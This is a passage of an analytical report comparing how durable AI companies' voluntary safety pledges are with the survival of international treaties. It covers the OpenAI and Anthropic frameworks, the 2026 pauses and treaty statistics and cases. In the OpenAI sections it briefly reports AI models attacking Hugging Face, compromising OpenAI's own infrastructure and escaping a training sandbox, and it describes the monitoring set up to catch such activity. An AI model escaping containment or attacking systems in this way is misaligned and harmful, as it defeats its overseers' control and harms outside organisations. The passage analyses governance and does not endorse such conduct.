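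The reorganisation is weak evidence that the planned share sale weakened OpenAI's safety promises. The company still had people assessing the risks, and about a week after the reported change it reached its most inconvenient finding so far, that it could not rule out "Critical" cybersecurity abilities in an upcoming model called Astra. Splitting up the work could still make such findings less likely later, but a week is too short to tell.

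### What the change of administration did

President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. Three days later he issued an order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. Neither order ended the White House commitments, but the companies had made them to the Biden administration, which had now left office. The companies meant the commitments to run until regulation replaced them, so the new administration's hostility to regulation should have made them last longer.

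Anthropic is the clearest example of a signatory that reaffirmed the voluntary commitments, but it did so only after The Midas Project noticed that they had disappeared from the company's website. No procedure required the other fifteen signatories to say whether they still considered themselves committed.

It is unclear whether compliance fell after the inauguration. Wang and colleagues' audit covered only the period before it, and there is no comparable audit from afterwards. Someone could repeat the audit and compare the results, though new state and European laws would make any change harder to interpret.

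The Seoul promise is a partial test of whether companies promised safety frameworks only to please the Biden administration, because its deadline, the Paris summit, came three weeks after Trump's inauguration. Vice President JD Vance said at the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration. Meta still published its first safety framework that month. If pleasing Biden's administration had been their only motive, companies would have had little reason to follow through, although they had also made the promise to the British and South Korean governments.

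The new administration may have had more influence on the frameworks' content, but the timing of the changes is weak evidence for this. Google DeepMind added its competitor clause in February 2025 and OpenAI added one in April, but Anthropic had widened its own exception in October 2024, before the election. Rivalry between the companies explains all three changes at least as well as political pressure does.

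Google's decision about weapons fits a political explanation better. In 2018, after protests by its staff, the company promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed that promise in February 2025, after more than six years. Its executives said that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead, which was close to the new administration's reasoning. This is moderate evidence that the turn towards competitiveness mattered, though Google would have had a commercial reason to want defence contracts under any president.

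### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government applied political pressure openly in the Pentagon dispute, so we don't have to infer it from timing. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and when Anthropic would not give way, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

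The courts have disagreed about this. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that a federal court in California found in August that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October.

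Anthropic kept this promise under severe pressure, going to court and losing government business rather than dropping its limits. The limits restricted what one customer could do with a finished model, and Anthropic could keep selling that model to everyone else, whereas a pause would have stopped all sales of it. The limits also covered two specific uses, so the company could not easily claim to be keeping them while giving the Pentagon what it wanted.

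Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic an ultimatum on 24 February 2026, the same day the company published the framework without the pause pledge. The evidence that the rewrite was a concession to the Pentagon is weak. The Pentagon was objecting to limits on military use, which Anthropic kept, and had not asked the company to drop the pause pledge. Anthropic is also unlikely to have written such a long policy in response to a dispute that reached a crisis that week.

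### Stricter safeguards in May 2025

Anthropic's activation of its ASL-3 safeguards is the best evidence that a written framework can change what a company does. The framework had described both the threshold and the safeguards in advance. Anthropic says it developed increasingly accurate classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, to comply. It applied them while it was still unsure whether the model was dangerous enough to need them, and no public disaster had pressured it to act.

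Other explanations cannot fully account for why Anthropic acted with this particular model, and the framework explains it better. Every developer had an interest in avoiding a biological attack planned with its model, and that interest did not depend on a threshold.

The promise was also easier to keep than a pause pledge. The safeguards required engineering work and computing power, but Anthropic did not have to withhold a product, because it released Claude Opus 4 on the day it activated them. It had also narrowed the security part of the standard shortly beforehand. A company that has to build safeguards before it can sell a model has a strong incentive to build them quickly. If it does not know how to build them, the same promise requires a delay of unknown length, which is much harder to accept.

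### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld a finished model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the general public. It said the model was a leap in hacking ability, and offered it only to selected organisations that would use it to secure their software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear.

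Anthropic's written framework does not explain this decision well. Version 3.0, two months old at the time, no longer referred to cyber operations or included a general pledge to pause. The restriction is therefore better described as restraint without a promise than as a kept promise. It counts against the idea that companies hold back only when a written commitment requires it.

Self-interest may have contributed. A major criminal attack using the model would have hurt Anthropic as well as the victims, and offering large organisations early access probably brought it goodwill and customers. The restraint was also temporary. On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Anyone who had relied on Anthropic's judgement in April could cite no promise in June if those safeguards seemed inadequate.

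### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI's pause is the most informative case because a framework, an incident and self-interest all gave the company reasons to pause within a few weeks, and it described its measures in enough detail to partly separate the effects of these pressures.

After the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then restored this work piece by piece under stricter controls.

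On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. A model reaches that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a high-level goal. OpenAI paused all internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. Astra had not been involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

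On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a wider slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company had also expanded its monitoring. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If the system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

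OpenAI estimated that monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. This is less than a fifth of the company's total computing power, because the estimate leaves out work that it does not monitor. Monitoring is still a large expense, and it continues indefinitely, unlike a two-week pause.

OpenAI gave slightly different explanations to different audiences. In its post, it cited the Hugging Face incident, the evidence about Astra and rapid progress in its internal research. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026). Fortune also noted that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical threshold. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, put the escape first.

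The coverage of each measure is a better guide to its cause than these statements.

| Measure | What it covered | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Stop running frontier models with code execution or internet tools | Research clusters, from July | The incident, since OpenAI had not yet made a Critical finding |
| Pause activities below the new security bar | Astra, from 7 August | The framework |
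| Monitor all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools | Models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Mainly the incident |
| Monitor all other use with tools | Astra, from 7 August | The framework |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | Latest models intended for deployment | Both |

Before the incident, OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, one level below Critical, and had not required such complete monitoring for it. The rating did not change in August, so the Critical threshold cannot explain why OpenAI extended the monitoring to models at Sol's level. The threshold does explain the restrictions on Astra, which had not attacked anyone. OpenAI imposed them within a day of concluding that the model might have crossed the threshold.

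The framework therefore had some effect of its own. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) likewise described the slowdown as something the framework required, and a White House official said that OpenAI had told the administration about it voluntarily. But we can't know whether OpenAI would have acted as quickly, or interpreted the threshold as strictly, if its models had not just broken into another company.

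Self-interest is harder to isolate because it favoured both pausing and continuing. OpenAI acknowledged in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that its models had also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure, so it needed better security whatever it had promised. It also faced pressure from researchers. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed Pacing the Frontier, a statement in favour of slowing down, according to the business blog SmarterX. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported that Altman said the shift towards safety would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain confidence in American AI companies. By then the federal government had also begun to restrict some model releases, so the political pressure on companies was no longer only to move fast.

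Whether OpenAI fully kept its promise depends on how strictly one reads it. Some training and evaluation of Astra continued under the new controls, and OpenAI decided for itself what controls were strict enough. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold and described stronger safeguards for its release. OpenAI had launched the model by 11 September, about five weeks after the company's first warning. That speed could mean that OpenAI had prepared well or that the threshold was less of an obstacle than its name suggests.

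On the day it disclosed the pause, OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the rewrite to models approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI have both changed rules around the time they first had to apply them, so this rewrite is worth watching closely. OpenAI says it plans to build on the existing framework and cover more stages of training, which would make it stricter. The new text could still relax the rules for the Critical level while adding safeguards elsewhere.

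OpenAI stopped again in September, when it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped a training sandbox, an environment meant to contain it. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company's claim that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI did not attribute the pause to a new capability threshold, so the incident is the more likely cause. Incidents seem effective at making companies stop, but they are a poor substitute for a promise because the company acts only after something has gone wrong.

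### Calls for shared limits

Anthropic did not join OpenAI's August pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. In the following months, OpenAI increasingly asked for arrangements that would cover everyone.

At a staff meeting in September, Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Later that month, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for compatible national and international standards, common measurements and shared rules for reporting incidents, with the United States in the lead. Several industry leaders had by then called for a coordinated slowdown, Reuters (2026) noted in *OpenAI Calls For US To Take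 Lead in Global Efforts*.

OpenAI made its most direct proposal on 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued that AI companies should agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

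OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. If a model gives a text of *N* units a total probability *P*, its perplexity is *P*^(−1/*N*). A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely next units, so lower is better.

Perplexity would be difficult to use as a shared limit because it depends on the text and on how a company divides that text into units. Two models that give a passage the same total probability predict it equally well, but if one divides it into 100 units and the other into 50, the first could have a perplexity of 3 and the second a perplexity of 9. Companies could avoid this by agreeing on a common unit and a common text, but perplexity would still miss improvements that come from letting a model reason for longer before it answers. Faisal reports that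 Jakub Pachocki, the OpenAI chief scientist who proposed the measure, accepts that it is hard to compare across companies and misses these improvements. OpenAI calculated its published scores on its own internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

The proposal also lacks the parts that would make it enforceable. As Constantin notes, Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The education technologist Stephen Downes (2026) was harsher in *People must remain in control of the future*, calling it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That seems too dismissive of a first proposal, but no company could currently break the agreement OpenAI describes, because it sets no numerical limit.

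Faisal observes that Altman and Brockman did not mention a role for government, whereas Amodei proposed legislation the same day. But OpenAI's governance paper proposes combining collective action among the companies with government measures that change their incentives and help with monitoring. Governments could supply the checks and penalties that the November proposal leaves out.

Both companies now argue that unilateral promises put careful developers at a disadvantage. OpenAI says shared rules are needed so that cautious companies are not left behind, and Anthropic had already made its promises to delay depend on its competitors. This is an unusual admission from companies that spent three years publishing such promises, and it fits the theoretical argument that a pledge is hard to sustain against a rival that never made one. The position is also convenient, because supporting a limit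 that does not exist places no restriction on a company, and the company can blame the absence of an agreement for whatever it does next.

The companies' behaviour suggests that the argument against pausing alone is too strong for short pauses. OpenAI slowed down in August while its main rival carried on, launched Astra within weeks, and then had so much demand that it temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview without waiting for others to do so. Companies at the frontier can evidently hold back alone for weeks, and perhaps for a couple of months. None of these cases shows that a company would hold back alone for a year, which is closer to what the old pause pledges could have required.

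OpenAI did say, regardless of what rivals do, that it "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. But OpenAI itself would decide whether a system threatened that control, and the pressure Karnofsky describes would affect that decision too. The company also writes in its published principles that it expects to update its positions as it learns more, and it promises to be open about when and why.

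A shared agreement might reduce the competitive disadvantage of stopping, but it would be difficult to reach. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman described to employees three proposals the industry had discussed, and predicts that OpenAI will find getting every frontier developer to agree even harder than slowing down. Each company would also need a reliable way to tell whether the others were complying. Without one, a company that had promised to pause if everyone else did would be waiting for evidence it couldn't get.

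## How long treaties survive: the statistics

States have made and left enough treaties for researchers to study statistically how long treaties last. The most useful study for this comparison is *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (Nyarko 2019), a survival analysis of 7,966 agreements that the United States made between 1982 and 2012.

### Two ways for the United States to bind itself

Most countries have one procedure for joining an international agreement, but the United States has two. The president can submit the agreement to the Senate as a treaty, which needs a two-thirds vote, or make an executive agreement, usually under a broad statute that Congress has already passed. Congress occasionally approves a finished executive agreement by simple majorities in both houses, as it did with the North American Free Trade Agreement. In an estimated 5% to 6% of cases, the president acts on executive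 authority alone.

Both forms bind the United States equally in international law, so the study compares two levels of domestic approval. It can't show how much longer a binding promise lasts than a voluntary one, because every agreement in it is binding.

This evidence bears on the theory that a difficult approval process screens out half-committed governments. Lisa Martin applied the theory to the Senate's vote and expected treaties to be more reliable than agreements made without that vote. Oona Hathaway expected treaties to be less reliable, because a president can more easily withdraw from them unilaterally and Congress may never pass the laws needed to carry them out.

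### How Nyarko measured an agreement's end

The State Department publishes a yearly list of the agreements in force for the United States, and a companion guide records which ones have dropped off since the previous edition. Nyarko counted an agreement as ended when it dropped off. This method can date an ending slightly late. For example, the START I nuclear treaty expired in December 2009 but was still on the 2010 list.

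About 5% of the agreements, or roughly 400, were Senate-approved treaties. By 2012, 20% of all the agreements, or about 1,590, had ended. The agreements had been in force for a total of 129,518 agreement-years (an agreement-year is one agreement in force for one year), so the hazard, or rate at which they ended, was around 1.2% a year.

To compare the two forms, Nyarko used the Cox model, a standard tool from medical research:

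*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) · e^(*βx*)

Here *h*₀(*t*) is the hazard for an executive agreement of age *t*, and *x* is 1 for a Senate-approved treaty and 0 for an executive agreement. Fitting the model to the data gives an estimate of *β*. If *β* is −1.2, for example, e^−1.2 is about 0.3, so a treaty's hazard at any age is about 30% of that of an executive agreement of the same age. The model allows the hazard to change as agreements get older.

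Nyarko also controlled for the president who signed the agreement, its subject (in 38 categories) and the partner country. Some versions also controlled for divided government and for the president's strength in the Senate. One measure of strength multiplies each party's seats by how often its members vote together, then subtracts the opposition's result from the president's party's result. If the president's party had 55 seats and 90% unity, and the opposition had 45 seats and 80% unity, the score would be 49.5 − 36 = 13.5.

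Treaties lasted longer than executive agreements in every version of Nyarko's analysis. He couldn't identify which executive agreements the president had made alone, so he assumed they were the shortest-lived ones and dropped up to a tenth of all the agreements on that basis, and treaties still lasted longer.

### Yearly hazards of about 2% and 0.5%

The study's best-known result is that a typical executive agreement made in 1982 had a 50% chance of breaking down by 2012, against 15% for a Senate-approved treaty. If *h* is a constant yearly hazard, the share still standing after 30 years is (1 − *h*)^30. For executive agreements:

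(1 − *h*)^30 = 0.50, so *h* = 1 − 0.50^(1/30) ≈ 2.3%.

For treaties:

(1 − *h*)^30 = 0.85, so *h* = 1 − 0.85^(1/30) ≈ 0.5%.

The 50% figure is probably too high. An earlier draft of the study also gives 40% and 14% for the same typical agreement. The two pairs are consistent if 50% and 15% are cumulative hazards, which are sums of the yearly hazards and exceed the chance of ending because an agreement can end only once. A hazard of 1.67% a year adds up to 50% over 30 years, but the chance of ending in that time is 1 − 0.9833^30, or about 40%. A hazard of 0.5% a year adds up to 15% and gives a 14% chance of ending. So the yearly hazards were probably about 1.7% and 0.5%, which still makes executive agreements more than three times as likely to end in any given year.

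The "typical" agreement combines the most common subject, country and president in the data, which makes it a defence agreement with Mexico signed under President Reagan. Only 1% of defence agreements were treaties, so the estimate for treaties relies mostly on how long treaties on other subjects lasted.

A constant hazard is a simplification. The agreements that ended lasted 7.3 years on average, but they would have lasted between nine and ten if the hazard had been constant and the United States had signed agreements at an even pace. This suggests that the risk was higher in an agreement's early years.

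### Whether executive agreements were meant to be short

The most damaging criticism, from Koremenos (2019) in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, is that Nyarko didn't control for how long the parties intended an agreement to last. Many executive agreements are short by design. The United States and Taiwan, for example, made four successive agreements on surplus farm goods between 1957 and 1967, changing the products and amounts each time. Nyarko's method would count each expiry in such a series as a failure, even though the cooperation continued.

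Koremenos examined 76 agreements from her random sample that involved the United States. Executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to have a planned end, and far more likely to deal with unpredictable conditions such as commodity prices.

Planned expiry could account for the whole difference between executive agreements and treaties. Suppose executive agreements without an end date were as durable as treaties, so that 14% of them ended within 30 years. If the other 30% of executive agreements expired as planned in that time, the total would be 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.14, or about 40%, which matches the observed share. A figure of 30% is quite plausible, since most international agreements in Koremenos's wider sample have a planned end. The controls for subject area should already remove some of this effect, because they compare farm deals mainly with other farm deals. Nyarko argues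 that a short term can itself reflect doubts about a partner's reliability. That may be true of some agreements, but it is a poor explanation for the short term of a three-year food sale.

Koremenos's criticism seriously weakens the conclusion that Senate approval makes promises last, but it strengthens the contrast between binding agreements and AI companies' pledges. The companies' pause pledges had no end dates, so the fair comparison is with binding agreements that ended early. If many of the endings in Nyarko's data were planned, the hazard of a binding agreement breaking down early is even lower than 1.7%.

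### What the State Department's list leaves out

Swaine (2019), in *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, points out that the list doesn't say why an agreement ended. The United States may have withdrawn, the other side may have withdrawn, or both may have replaced the agreement with a better one. Only the first counts against American reliability. The list can also make agreements look more durable than they are, because an agreement can stay on the list after a state has violated it for years or everyone has forgotten about it.

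Nobody has measured how common it is for agreements to stay on the books after they stop operating. If officials are slower to remove old treaties than old executive agreements, part of the gap in recorded survival between the two comes from record-keeping.

Swaine also doubts that presidents choose the treaty form to show other countries that they are serious. In two of the three cases Nyarko cites, SALT II and the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, American senators insisted on a treaty. In the third, the Philippines wanted both countries' senates to consider an agreement on US bases, and the Philippine senate rejected it.

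Nyarko found some support for the signalling theory. A treaty's hazard was about 27% of an executive agreement's when the president was weak in the Senate, which made approval harder to win, and about 31% when the president was strong there. The direction of this difference fits the theory, but the difference is small, and Nyarko calls the evidence preliminary.

### Which agreements get through the Senate

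Margaret Taylor, a former lawyer for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, accepts Nyarko's statistics, but in the process she describes, durability has little influence on the form an agreement takes. In *Senate Treatment of Select International Agreements, 2013–2018* (2019), she recalls that the committee's staff looked for treaties that could pass unanimously and tried to keep campaign groups from noticing them. Seventeen passed this way, on subjects such as extradition, fisheries and maritime boundaries. The UN disabilities convention had failed in 2012 with 61 votes, six fewer than it needed. The Obama administration then designed the Paris climate agreement to not require Senate approval, and made the Iran nuclear deal as a set of nonbinding political commitments.

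If the Senate mostly approves uncontroversial treaties, we should expect those treaties to last. Nyarko's controls can't rule out this explanation, because a president's general strength in the Senate is a poor guide to how controversial a particular agreement is. But some evidence suggests it isn't the full explanation. Controlling for subject barely changed Nyarko's result, so the Senate would have to be selecting mainly within subjects, for example by approving the least controversial tax and defence agreements. Taylor's examples also come from after the period Nyarko studied, by which time the Senate had become more hostile to treaties.

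Taylor concludes that obscure matters can become treaties while major ones end up in forms that are "less legally binding, less durable". This is worrying for AI because an agreement to limit frontier AI would be a major matter, and American negotiators might well choose an executive agreement or a political commitment for it. The 0.5% hazard for Senate-approved treaties is therefore probably too optimistic for such an agreement.

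### How often states leave

A treaty can also survive when a member leaves. Helfer's *Exiting Treaties* counts roughly 1,500 denunciations and withdrawals from about 5,400 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, and concludes that leaving is infrequent but a regular part of how treaties work.

Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* uses a narrower definition of exit, counting only cases in which one state left while the others remained bound. From 1945 to 2010, states ratified 2,579 multilateral treaties a total of 74,255 times and left in this way 572 times, or fewer than eight exits per thousand ratifications. If the average ratification had been in place for 20 years, the yearly exit rate would be about 0.04%.

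Figures on international organisations are similar. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) draws on a record of 488 exits since 1914. According to an article in the political science publication Good Authority, 387 were withdrawals and 101 were suspensions, and withdrawals haven't become more frequent over the past 10 to 15 years. A country withdrew from at least one organisation in about 2% of country-years. Because countries belong to many organisations, the chance of withdrawing from any one of them is far lower. For a country with 50 memberships, it would again be about 0.04% a year.

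These very low rates can make treaties look safer than they are. Most memberships demand little of a state, while a treaty limiting AI would demand much more of the few states able to build the most advanced models, and would depend more on them. Using survival models covering 532 organisations, von Borzyskowski found that withdrawals in general don't end an organisation, but that the departure of a founding member can speed its end. The withdrawal of an economically powerful state seemed to help organisations survive, often because they reformed or the state came back. A state that left an AI treaty might train a dangerous model before it could be persuaded to return.

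Schmidt also estimated that in the seven years after a state left a treaty, the other members ratified 7.9% fewer agreements with that state, while countries outside the treaty didn't react similarly. After exits from security and economic treaties, the decline extended to agreements on other subjects. This is some of the best evidence that breaking off a legal commitment carries a penalty, and it goes against Downs and Jones's view that the damage stays within similar agreements. But a 7.9% drop is a small loss for a government that believes it could win a race to build superintelligence.

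### Surviving without achieving much

A treaty's survival is only valuable if the treaty changes what states do. *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (Hoffman et al., 2022) reviewed 224 studies of treaties' effects and found that treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved what their makers intended, but that treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security mostly didn't. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature that seemed likely to help in those fields.

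A review like this can miss successes, because it is very hard to estimate how many weapons a state would have built without an arms treaty. But the result seriously weakens any argument for an AI treaty that rests only on how long treaties last, since an AI treaty would be closer to arms control than to trade. Koremenos gives an example of how a treaty's age can mislead. The United States has an open-ended commitment to the convention against racial discrimination, which she thinks required little change in its behaviour. The Cold War coffee agreements had end dates, but they required the United States to help police export quotas, against its own free-market principles.

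### Pause pledges beside treaties

Three pause pledges, those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have lasted long enough to compare with these figures. The comparison depends heavily on what counts as the end of a pledge.

On a strict definition, a pledge ends when the company removes it. Anthropic removed its pledge after 29 months. OpenAI was still acting on its pledge after 32 months, in August 2026, and METR still found conditions for halting in Google DeepMind's framework after 19 months. One removal in a combined 80 months is a hazard of 1.25% a month, or about a 14% chance of removal within a year (1 − 0.9875^12).

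On a looser definition, a pledge ends when the company first lets itself relax its safeguards because of what competitors do. This happened after 13 months at Anthropic, 16 at OpenAI and 9 at Google DeepMind. Three endings in a combined 38 months is a hazard of 7.9% a month, or about a 63% chance of ending within a year.

| What ends | Yearly hazard |
|---|---|
| Senate-approved treaty | 0.5% |
| Executive agreement | 1.7% (2.3% from the best-known figure) |
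| Pause pledge, when the company removes it | 14% |
| Pause pledge, when the company adds an exception for competitors | 63% |

Companies removed their pause pledges at about eight times the rate at which executive agreements ended, but this is suggestive at best. Even if pause pledges were exactly as durable as executive agreements, there would be about an 11% chance of at least one removal in 80 months, so a single removal can't rule out equal durability. All the pledge data also come from the pledges' first three years, when the agreements Nyarko studied seem to have been at greater risk too.

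The looser definition gives a more striking result, but only if the companies acted independently. At a hazard of 1.7% a year, a particular pledge has about a 2.3% chance of ending within 16 months, and three independent pledges have roughly a one in 90,000 chance of all ending in that time. But these companies watch one another closely, and an exception for competitors is a response to other companies. If the three changes were a single industry-wide shift, the chance is again about 2.3%. States also follow one another out of treaties. In Schmidt's data, only 222 of the 572 exits were the first from their treaty.

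The comparison also counts treaties as whole agreements but company commitments as single clauses. A treaty stays on the State Department's list even if its members reinterpret its most important article, while a pause pledge counts as ended once its wording changes. None of the twelve published frameworks had ended as a whole document by December 2025, so by that measure their hazard was zero, lower than that of Senate-approved treaties. A fair test would also track individual treaty clauses, recording every amendment, waiver and reinterpretation, and would certainly find higher treaty hazards.

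Selection is the hardest problem to fix, because states and companies choose the form of a promise partly by how difficult it will be to keep. Many of the agreements Nyarko studied cover postal services, visas and scientific cooperation, which few governments have reason to abandon. A pause pledge is much harder to keep. Some of the gap in the table must come from this difference in difficulty, but average hazards can't show how much.

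## Treaties that held, treaties that were left and treaties that never bound

This section looks at six well-documented treaties that came under strain, because average survival rates reveal little about what happens when a binding promise becomes hard to keep. The six are not a random sample. The table counts time from each treaty's entry into force.

| Treaty | Main duty | How a party may leave | How long it lasted |
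|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | After four years, with one year's notice | Nearly 38 years so far, and no party has left |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (1972) | Build no nationwide defence against long-range missiles | Six months' notice, if extraordinary events jeopardise its supreme interests | 29 years 8 months |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (1987) | Destroy all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | The same | 31 years 2 months |
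| Landmine ban (1997) | Never use, make, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines | Six months' notice with reasons, but not during an armed conflict | 13 to 22 years for the five states that left, and 27 years so far for the treaty |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | Set a national climate target every five years and report on progress | After three years, with one year's notice | 4 years and then almost 5 for the United States |
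| New START (2010) | Keep long-range nuclear forces under fixed caps | Three months' notice, if extraordinary events jeopardise its supreme interests | 15 years, the longest its text allowed |

### How the Montreal Protocol became stricter

The Montreal Protocol made it expensive for countries to stay out. From 1990, members could not import the controlled chemicals from countries that had not joined, and from 1993 they could not export the chemicals to those countries either. As membership grew, a country that refused to join lost more suppliers and customers. In the repeated game between rivals, this is like a penalty that increases with every new member.

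Members can also tighten the controls without a new ratification. They try to agree by consensus and can fall back on a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. The change, called an adjustment, normally binds every member, including those that voted against it, six months after official notice. In 1987, industrialised countries promised to halve their consumption of CFCs, the main ozone-destroying chemicals, by the late 1990s. By 1992, they had agreed to end it by 1996.

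This procedure covers only chemicals already on the list. Adding new ones takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Members agreed in 2016 to an amendment to cut HFCs, greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs, but the United States did not ratify it until 2022.

AI companies' safety frameworks are at least as flexible as the Montreal Protocol, but each company can change its own commitments alone. A member of the Protocol that wanted looser controls had to persuade the other members.

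Ratification did not guarantee compliance. Russia missed the 1996 deadline and stopped making CFCs only at the end of 2000, after other governments had helped pay to close its factories. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that air monitoring showed emissions of CFC-11, one of the banned chemicals, had been rising for about five years, although governments were reporting almost no production. Later measurements traced much of the rise to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell again.

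The Montreal Protocol is the most encouraging precedent for an AI treaty, but it addressed an easier problem. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, while an AI company that holds back its most capable model has only weaker ones to sell. Richer members also paid poorer ones to comply. If Downs and colleagues are right that most of the early cuts came before ratification, the original treaty required less than it seemed to, though that argument applies less well to the stricter deadlines that followed.

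### The ABM Treaty and the record of what the Senate approved

In a 1972 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to shield their whole territories against each other's missiles, because a shield on one side would have encouraged the other to build more missiles. The treaty stayed in force despite one clear breach. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, at a site the treaty did not allow. It denied the violation for years, admitted it in 1989 and then dismantled the radar.

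The Reagan administration's attempt to reinterpret the ABM Treaty in 1985 shows most clearly what ratification added. Senators could go back to the 1972 hearings, where officials had explained the treaty before the Senate voted on it. Senator Sam Nunn concluded from those hearings that the new reading was wrong, and Congress then restricted money for tests that went beyond the traditional reading. When the Senate approved the INF Treaty in 1988, it attached a condition that the United States would interpret that treaty as the president and the Senate had both understood it at the time of approval.

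Nobody had comparable power over OpenAI when it interpreted its own safeguard rule narrowly for GPT-5.3-Codex. Critics could argue about the wording and cite California's law, but they had no record of hearings and no control over the company's budget.

Ratification did much less to prevent exit. By the late 1990s, many American politicians wanted missile defences against countries such as North Korea, which had never been a party to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. President George W. Bush gave six months' notice of withdrawal in December 2001, and the treaty ended in June 2002. The Senate had approved the treaty, but Bush left it without a vote in Congress. Thirty-two members of the House sued, and a federal court dismissed the case.

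Russia called the withdrawal a mistake. The day after it took effect, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a nuclear arms treaty that had never entered into force. This fairly mild penalty supports Downs and Jones's view that states punish broken or abandoned agreements mostly in the same field.

### The INF Treaty after Russia's breach

The INF Treaty required deep changes, and the two sides initially made them. Within three years of the treaty's entry into force, they had destroyed 2,692 missiles under inspection. The inspections ended in 2001, as planned, so each side then had to rely mainly on its own intelligence to detect violations.

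In July 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Russia denied it and accused the United States of breaking the treaty with missile-defence launchers in Europe. By 2017, American officials were saying that Russia had deployed the missile. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019 and left that August. Sixteen days later, it tested a ground-launched missile of a type the treaty had banned.

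A survival analysis would count this treaty as lasting 31 years. If the American account is right, one of its two main parties had stopped following the central rule at least five years before the treaty ended, so the commitment lasted closer to 26 years by the definition of durability used for company promises.

The treaty made the breach harder for Russia to explain. The United States could point to a precise range limit that Russia had accepted, and NATO governments publicly endorsed the accusation before the United States left. But Russia kept the missile throughout those five years, despite its legal duty and the accusation.

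Afterwards, Russia announced a moratorium on deploying such missiles in any region unless the United States did so first. NATO dismissed the offer because, in its view, Russia had already deployed them. Russia abandoned the moratorium in August 2025, after six years, though it is doubtful whether the moratorium had ever limited Russian deployments.

### Five departures from the landmine ban

No state withdrew from the landmine ban in its first 26 years. Then Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice between June and August 2025, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. They left because Russia, which had never joined, had invaded Ukraine and might threaten them next.

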